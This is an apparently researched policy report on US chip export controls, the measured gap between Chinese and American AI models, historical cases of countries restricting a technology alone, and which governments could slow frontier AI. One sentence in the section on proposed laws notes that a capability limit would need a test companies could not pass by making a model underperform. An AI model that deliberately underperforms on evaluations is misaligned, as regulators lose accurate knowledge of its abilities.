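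Two weaknesses in the controls helped China. Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of new chipmaking tools and parts but, as of early 2025, still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. The companies, which stood to lose Chinese business, argued that local engineers would quickly take over the work if they left. Controls on high-bandwidth memory came six months after the press reported they were likely, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it. Anthropic says China still cannot make this memory at scale.

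The controls may also have spurred China to make more of its own chips. They gave Huawei and SMIC customers who could no longer buy the best foreign chips, and Beijing's limits on the H200 preserved that market even when Washington reopened sales. Beijing's large chip subsidies began years before the controls, so the controls did not start the drive for self-sufficiency, but they probably strengthened it. Judging by the output figures above, the added production has not come close to replacing the foreign chips China lost.

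### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the scores of American models, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, according to Epoch AI.

Companies release models every few weeks or months, and two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose American companies release models that score 100 on January 1, 110 on May 1 and 120 on September 1, and a Chinese model released on October 1 scores 108.

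| Method | When American models reached that level | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use the next American model above | May 1 | 5 months |
| Use the next American model below | January 1 | 9 months |
| Draw a smooth line through the American scores | About April 7 | Just under 6 months |

The models are the same in every row. The smooth line, which scaling01 prefers, is usually the best choice, but using it means assuming steady progress between releases.

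A gap in points converts only roughly to months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months and eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures are compatible if the frontier rose faster than its trend in 2026, or if a few large releases affected the averages.

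Percentage gaps on Epoch AI's index are even less informative, because they depend on where the scale starts. The American model GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152, so a gap of eight points is only about 5% of its score, even though it represents four to seven months of progress.

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
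| Mozilla, 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 6% |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | About 3% |

The Mozilla figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Stanford figure comes from Business Today (2026), which quotes the AI Index's conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead since early 2025. This conclusion contradicts Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model was American, which shows how much the measured gap depends on the tests. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows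 the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, which published *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), is state-owned and has reason to present the gap as small.

All these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so a comparison of public models then would have understated the American lead. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models private, which would make a comparison based on open-weight models overstate the lead. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in public models in 2026, and there is no sign in these estimates that it has widened since the controls began.

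### The missing comparison

The controls applied to all of China, so there is no clean comparison for measuring their effect on Chinese AI as a whole. There is also no useful baseline from before the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which started the race to build large language models, less than two months after the first controls, and Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China starts in 2023. China's AI rules, investment climate and chip subsidies also changed over the same years.

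Other countries are a poor guide to how China would have done without the controls. Britain, France and Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, yet none of them has had a model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023, so Chinese developers might have trailed even without controls. But China has more AI researchers, larger technology companies and more state money than those countries, so it might also have caught up.

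The evidence is better for individual companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American firms. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target. They lost about $130 billion in combined stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The paper found no sign that they replaced the lost business by bringing supply chains home or moving them to friendly countries.

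This is good evidence that controls cut commercial ties further than the rules require, at a cost to the country that imposes them. It is weak evidence about the pace of Chinese AI, since a Chinese company that loses an American supplier may find another. A similar study could eventually compare the ten companies that Washington approved for H200s with those it did not approve. But the approved companies include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which would probably have grown faster than the others anyway.

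### Whether the controls explain the gap

Supporters of the controls can point to Chinese developers' own complaints. DeepSeek has acknowledged that limited access to chips held it back. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese companies who say compute is a main constraint and blame export controls for it. These executives have an interest in persuading their government to help them, but not in persuading Washington that its policy works. Workarounds also suggest that the controls have an effect, since companies would not smuggle chips or do their most important training abroad if good enough Chinese chips were plentiful at home.

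Anthropic adds that better methods don't make up for missing compute, because a lead in compute for experiments produces a growing lead in methods too. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, credits the controls with helping American companies establish a seven-month lead, but he offers no comparison to show how much of that lead the controls caused.

Opponents reply that a policy should be judged by what developers can build, and that Chinese developers have stayed close to US ones. In early 2025, Rhodium Group reported that the US officials who designed the controls expected their effect to become clearer once Blackwell chips dominated data centers outside China, which Rhodium expected by 2026. Blackwell is now widespread, and the gap between US and Chinese models measured in 2026 is no wider than the average since 2023. The prediction has failed so far, though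 Chinese developers' use of rented Blackwell chips may be part of the reason.

The compute figures also imply a larger gap than four to seven months. Suppose Chinese developers had one-eleventh of their American rivals' compute and were alike in every other way. If compute doubles every six months, it takes about 21 months to grow elevenfold, so by the rule of thumb for lost compute they would be about 21 months behind. In the version of the model that counts AI research labor, they would be about 11 months behind. The rule of thumb predicts a gap of four to seven months for a developer with 45% to 63% of its rival's compute. Either Chinese developers have far more compute than the chip figures suggest, or they get much of their capability in other ways.

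tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from China's own compute, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, copied model outputs, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models. Anthropic sells those models and wants laws against the practice, but a former ByteDance researcher also described distillation as a shortcut that Chinese companies use to avoid building their own training data.

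Distillation weakens chip controls because a developer can copy some results of a large training run without doing the run itself. It also gives reason to expect a persistent gap between American and Chinese developers, since a developer cannot copy a model before it exists. Distillation still takes some compute, so Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would limit it too. For models of a slowdown, it matters more how large the gap would be if American developers stopped and Chinese developers had nothing new to copy.

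Both sides accept most of the same facts about smuggling, rented chips and distillation, but they disagree about whether governments can close these channels at an acceptable cost. Anthropic predicts an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if governments close them, but this is a scenario, not a model result. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued in April 2026 that leaving the Chinese market to others harms the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China, and Anthropic benefits when a rival is short of chips.

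The controls have probably cut Chinese compute substantially and held back Chinese chip production, but their effect on the gap between American and Chinese developers is uncertain. The effect could be close to zero if Chinese developers would have trailed by a few months anyway, or larger than the whole gap if they would otherwise have moved ahead. The November rule on rented compute may provide better evidence in 2027. If renting kept Chinese developers close, the gap should grow, starting with models whose training depends on large clusters. Even that result would be hard to interpret if the speed of American development changed or Congress passed a new law.

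### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

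The draft could affect Chinese developers more than American ones. A company that trains or runs a restricted model on rented computers in Malaysia might have to move that model abroad, and could then need both Beijing's permission and an American license for the data center. If Beijing refused, Chinese developers would lose some of the foreign compute that has helped them keep up.

The main loss to frontier development would be Chinese research that other developers now use for free. When DeepSeek published ways to cut the cost of training and running models, Rhodium Group expected foreign developers to adopt them and spend the savings on larger models. The exemption for published work would protect that exchange, but a cautious company might publish less if it first had to decide whether a method was on the list. The draft is too new for anyone to have measured this effect.

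## Case studies of countries that restricted a technology alone

When a government restricts a technology at home while other countries carry on, some of the lost work may reappear abroad. For example, some data centers seem to have moved to neighboring markets after the halts in Singapore and Amsterdam. Economists have studied three other restrictions more closely: the US limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, the European Union's data protection law, and the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. None of the three banned a technology outright, so they are imperfect guides to a halt in frontier AI.

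### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because it destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund that work. Many scientists saw the policy as a restriction because they had expected looser terms before Bush won the election.

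*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tests whether American authors fell behind foreign ones by more in human embryonic stem cell research than in research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It measures each field's output by counting later papers that cited its founding papers, 16 for stem cells and about 50 for RNA interference. Both breakthroughs came from the United States in 1998, scientists thought them similarly important, and few laboratories worked in both fields.

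American authors fell behind by 51% in 2001 and by 59% in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007. Over the whole period, US output was 35–40% below the expected level.

These figures compare American scientists with foreign ones, so they cannot separate lost work from work that moved abroad.

| Case | US papers | Papers elsewhere | World total | US papers as a share of papers elsewhere |
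|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 40 US papers lost | 60 | 100 | 160 | 60% |
| 25 US papers moved abroad | 75 | 125 | 200 | 60% |

The measured shortfall is 40% in both of the last two rows, but the number of papers worldwide falls by a fifth in one and stays the same in the other. Furman and colleagues detected no significant change in the field's worldwide output relative to RNA interference, but with only 16 founding papers, they could have missed a moderate fall.

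American scientists recovered partly by finding private money. At the 25 leading research universities, output fell by about a third on average but almost fully recovered after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by 46% and only partly recovered. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its embryonic work physically separate from anything federal grants paid for. State governments helped less because their money came later. New Jersey was the first state to pay out research grants, and it did so only in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way.

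American researchers also got around the policy by working with foreigners. Papers by all-American teams fell the most, while papers with both American and foreign authors dropped in 2001 but were unaffected afterward. The policy therefore shifted some work toward partners in other countries for a few years, but the United States kept its place in the field.

Output had already halved in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only that August and papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. Their estimate therefore combines the effect of the policy with the effect of waiting for it. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the gap mostly disappeared, except in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison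 because many laboratories worked on several kinds of stem cell, so the policy probably affected research on all of them. American stem cell research may also have been losing ground for other reasons.

### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

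Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and new app launches fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of use.

The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. If success were pure luck, halving launches would also halve hits. The actual drop in hits was close to that, with 44% fewer new apps reaching 10,000 installations. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually cut the value users get from apps by 32%, or by about 17.5% if developers can partly predict success.

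In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) blame Google for most of the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, then removed many that did not. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters.

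This is a strong objection to the figure for disappearing apps, but it explains the fall in new apps less well. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's rules did not apply. The number had begun to decline on both stores before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were preparing for it or that the app business was slowing anyway.

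Janßen and colleagues could not find a control group that would help to settle this. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38–50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the law affected developers everywhere, or something else drove apps out of the store. If the law was the cause, Europe reduced the world's output of apps as well as its own. Developers would also have had little to gain by moving, because relocating gets a company out of a rule on where work happens but not a rule on sales, which it can escape only by giving up the customers.

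Venture investment allows a better comparison between Europe and other places. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared monthly deals for technology startups in the EU with deals elsewhere from 2014 to early 2019. After GDPR took effect, deals for EU startups fell 26.1% relative to deals for American ones, and about 31% for startups that relied heavily on data, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The published paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018, which supports the view that the law caused the fall.

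In an earlier version of the study, the estimated fall was about 18%, according to ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018). That version covered only the first months after the law took effect, so the estimate depends on the period studied.

The fall is also relative. European investment was roughly flat while other regions grew, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Chill*. If American deals rise by 35% and European deals stay the same, European deals fall 26% relative to American ones. Investors who moved money from Europe to the United States would also raise the American figure and exaggerate the gap.

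*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) dealt with part of this problem by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not, since a general American boom would lift both. It found a 19.2% relative fall in European deals that had American investors and no EU investors. Europe therefore probably lost some investment because of the law. Neither study measured how much of that money went to startups elsewhere, so the effect on total investment worldwide is unknown.

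### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The office issued about 11,200 such orders during the war, in fields from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors could not receive a patent or disclose the invention without permission while an order was in force, and violators risked two years in prison. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted almost all the orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

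Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) instead compares inventions kept secret for different lengths of time. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, while one from 1945 was secret for only months. Among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the difference between those years among public patents. Most of the gap came from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and it then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could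 get permission to share secret inventions.

Secrecy orders also seem to have changed what firms worked on. A firm whose wartime patents in a field were all secret was 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field after the war than a firm with almost none, and the gap lasted until at least 1960. The effect was largest for small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks reduced research is more likely, because large firms would have responded more strongly if the cause were a switch to trade secrets.

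Gross tested whether the orders kept ideas out of public view by tracking technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. These words spread no faster than other new words until 1945, then became much more common in both patents and books once the orders ended. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. These results are good evidence that the ideas stayed out of print, but weak evidence that foreign governments did not learn them through spies. Gross also excluded patents from the atomic bomb project.

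The effect on total American invention is unclear, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross did not measure invention in other countries. He found movement only between fields inside the United States, since inventors needed permission to file patents abroad.

### How frontier AI differs

The stem cell policy withheld public money, and private donors could replace much of it because the sums were small. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Furman and colleagues warn that replacing federal money with private donations may be possible only for a few institutions and in small fields. Companies pay for most frontier AI, so withholding federal grants would hardly affect it. A legal limit on those companies would be much harder to escape than Bush's policy, so it could have a larger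 domestic effect than the stem cell study suggests.

GDPR applied to the makers of millions of apps, most of which had few users, and many of those developers could not justify the cost of complying. Frontier AI has far fewer firms, and a developer that spends billions of dollars on chips can easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. A similar rule would probably discourage new competitors more than it slowed the leaders. A direct limit is easier to enforce on a few companies than on thousands, and Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order within a day.

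Under the US stem cell policy, an American biologist could join a project in Israel or Britain without building anything. A frontier AI developer would need large data centers abroad, and other countries would probably take several years to build enough of them. A strict US limit on frontier AI development would therefore probably reduce world output in its field for longer than the stem cell policy did. Developers could soften the effect by renting existing foreign data centers, if the limit did not cover their work there.

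Frontier AI changes faster than medicine. American stem cell research took about six years to recover fully, and its worst period lasted three. Three years is a short time in medicine, but it is five to nine times the four to seven months by which the best public Chinese AI models trailed American ones in 2026. Secrecy would also lose its value sooner in AI, because a new method may be out of date before a wartime-style secrecy order ends.

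In 2001, no single country was poised to take the lead in stem cell research from the United States. Several had looser rules, but their funding was smaller than even the limited American amount. China is much better placed to take the lead in frontier AI. If the United States held back alone, the main risk would be that Chinese developers overtook American ones, whether or not any American work moved abroad.

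A close rival also changes the value of secrecy. The wartime orders kept new inventions from being published, but a similar order covering research methods would not stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. It might also do less harm at home than the wartime orders did, because frontier companies already keep many of their methods private.

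## Which governments hold leverage over frontier AI

A restriction achieves more when the government imposing it can regulate most of the industry. The American government can regulate most of the developers and computers involved in frontier AI. A few smaller countries control steps in chip production that no other country could quickly take over.

### Developers and computers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all have their headquarters in the United States. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, so Britain has some authority over one leading developer. The main foreign rivals are Chinese, but the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms was about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

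In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's GPU clusters, and China had 15%, by Epoch AI's count. In October 2026, using customs records to follow chips instead of clusters, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The methods differ too much for the two estimates to show that either country's share fell. The European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

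Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Ownership of AI compute is at least as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. If an American company owns a data center in Malaysia, the Malaysian government could shut it down, and the US government could order the company to stop using it.

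Developers can escape a government order more easily when it applies to a data center than when it applies to them. Epoch AI notes that customers other than the top frontier developers use much of the world's AI compute. A top developer that lost a data center could therefore outbid some of those customers for space elsewhere, but an order to the developer would still apply there.

### Suppliers that are hard to replace

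Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV lithography machines.

The table estimates what would happen if each government stopped these exports. The times are rough, since no government has tried a complete ban.

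| Government | What it could stop | When buyers would feel it | Main cost to itself | Who could substitute, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips designed by American companies | Weeks | Lost sales for its largest companies | Chinese designers, probably not at the same scale before the 2030s |
| Taiwan | Chips made by TSMC | Two to four months, as stocks run out | Its largest export, and goodwill from the United States, which supplies its weapons | Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants, in five years or more |
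| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Two to four months | Chips were about a fifth of its exports in 2024 | Micron, in two to four years |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | A year or more, or sooner if ASML also stopped servicing old ones | Sales of its most valuable company | Nobody today; perhaps China around 2030 |
| Japan | Photoresist and other chipmaking chemicals | Weeks to months | Customers who find other suppliers for good | Other chemical makers, in one to five years |

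Huawei's chips are the most likely substitute for American designs in China, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply, so a crisis over Taiwan would probably hurt Chinese developers more than American ones.

Japan's export controls on South Korea were a small test of whether buyers can replace a restricted supplier. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan began to require individual licenses for exports to South Korea of three materials used in chips and displays. South Korean chipmakers used their stocks, looked for other suppliers and kept their factories running. By 2022 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers, had fallen by more than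 80%, but it still bought most of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, from Japan. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A ban would have a larger effect than these controls did, because Japan kept granting licenses.

The target of a ban can also retaliate. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. In late May 2025 the US government told the main makers of chip design software to stop selling to China. It lifted the limits in early July as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its own curbs on rare earths.

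### The Dutch veto

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied against the sale. The Dutch government let the license expire, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

The United States then pushed for controls on older equipment. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licenses for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. That October, the United States extended its own rules to some models that the Dutch rules left out, and around the end of the year the Dutch government withdrew part of a license for machines that ASML was due to ship. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for the models that the United States had added. When the United States widened its controls again that December, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands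 and Japan because both had their own controls.

The Netherlands had reasons besides goodwill to cooperate with the United States. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and US export law claims authority over some foreign goods that depend on American technology. Either government can therefore block a sale to China. The cost fell mainly on ASML, which got more than a third of its 2024 sales from China. Some of those sales were to Chinese factories buying before the rules tightened further.

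China has shown that it can also put pressure on the Netherlands. In September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency control over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. Court documents showed that American officials had wanted the company's chief executive replaced, although the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

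If the Netherlands stopped all exports of EUV machines, and chipmakers could then only keep AI chip output at its current yearly level, frontier AI everywhere would be about seven months behind after one year of flat output, by the rule of thumb for lost compute. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a stock of 1 unit would grow to 3.3 units in the first year, with factories adding 2.3. If they added only 2.3 again in the second year, the stock would reach 5.6 units instead of 10.9, a 49% loss.

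The delay would probably be much shorter in practice. Chipmakers could use machines that now make phone chips to make AI processors, and newer chip designs get more computing from the same number of wafers. Factories would also be unaffected until they had installed the machines already delivered. Long before then, the United States, Taiwan and the rest of the EU would be pressing the Dutch government to give way. A small country would find it far harder to use this kind of veto against its allies than to use it against China with their support.

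### Laws that reach development

As of December 2026, none of the three main proposals from members of Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the models. A release rule may have little effect on the pace of development, because a company waiting for approval could still use the new model in its own research.

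The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

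A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on capability. If CAISI limited a company to doubling its compute each year instead of quadrupling it, progress would slow by 28% to 50%, depending on which version of Whitfill and colleagues' model is more accurate. A limit on capability would also cover gains from better methods, but officials would need a test that companies could not pass by making a model underperform.

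The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but its weakness is that most other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it unchanged in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI may outperform top experts before then.

The sponsors were still asking for comments when the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs released the outline in November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. President Trump could also veto any bill the new Congress passes.

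Other bills show the range of what Congress might try. A bill introduced in July would require the most powerful developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Hashim argues would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

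U.S. states also have some power. Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. None of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws. In June, a frontier developer proposed a federal law that would copy rules from California, New York and Illinois and preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

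The EU's strongest power is over its market. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the EU hurried to cover generative models in its AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Act exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, so these powers do not directly limit training in the United States. Developers can also withhold models from the EU. In 2024 Meta did this with its new models that process images, citing uncertainty about the rules, and released them elsewhere.

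The Chinese government has more power over AI companies than its written rules give it. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public have had to follow official rules, and some must pass a security assessment before launch. The rules do not cover models that companies use only internally. But in November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Chinese officials could probably stop a training run as quickly, but China would fall further behind the United States.

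### Pressure without a statute

The US government already influences frontier developers without any of these laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the same time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

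The government and the companies set the first deadlines on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire the auditors by December 31, then meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of these commitments limits how fast a company develops new models.

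A request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, came closer to that. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the request to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

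On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

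The companies publicly did part of what the NSA reportedly wanted. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources and concerns one field of research, where the companies had their own reasons for caution. They might resist a request to slow all their work, which would cost them far more. Still, after the June order that led Anthropic to disable two models, no developer can assume that a request from Washington is optional.

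VandeHei also reports that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, the United States already has a form of release licensing that Congress never passed. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act as formalizing the administration's current approach. Such informal power works fast, but outsiders cannot check how officials use it, and the next administration could drop it immediately.

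Companies that slow down without a government order take a legal risk. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Four subscribers to AI services then filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, according to Lau and colleagues. OpenAI still paused training of its most capable models on September 25. A company that slowed down to obey a statute would have a much stronger defense than one that had agreed with its competitors to slow down.

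### Speeding up and slowing down

The table gives rough upper limits on how much each government, acting alone, could speed up or slow down the world's frontier AI development over about two years. The American figures come from the estimates for tax breaks, grid connections, a federal moratorium and cuts in research compute.

| Government | Could speed up the frontier by | Could slow the frontier by |
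|---|---|---|
| United States | A few months | Eight to ten months, and more with direct limits on training |
| China | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless it cut off rare earths |
| European Union | Almost nothing | About two months |
| Netherlands | Weeks, if lithography machines were the main shortage | Seven months |

China can speed up or slow down its own developers much more than it can the frontier. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200 chips held up in Hong Kong, they would add about 30% to China's stock of chips at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 2 million H100s. If compute doubles every six months, that would move Chinese developers forward by a little over two months. The real gain would be smaller because China's stock has grown since then.

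The estimate for the EU assumes that a developer earns a fifth of its revenue there, loses all of it and cuts its compute in proportion. Investors would probably cover some of the loss. The EU's slow construction of data centers limits its power to speed up AI. By December 2025, OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI "gigafactories" in June 2025, but more than a year after it announced the program, construction had not begun.

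The Netherlands could help ASML grow. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the electricity grid around Eindhoven, partly to keep the company from expanding abroad. Any effect on AI would come years later, after ASML had built more machines and chipmakers had installed them.

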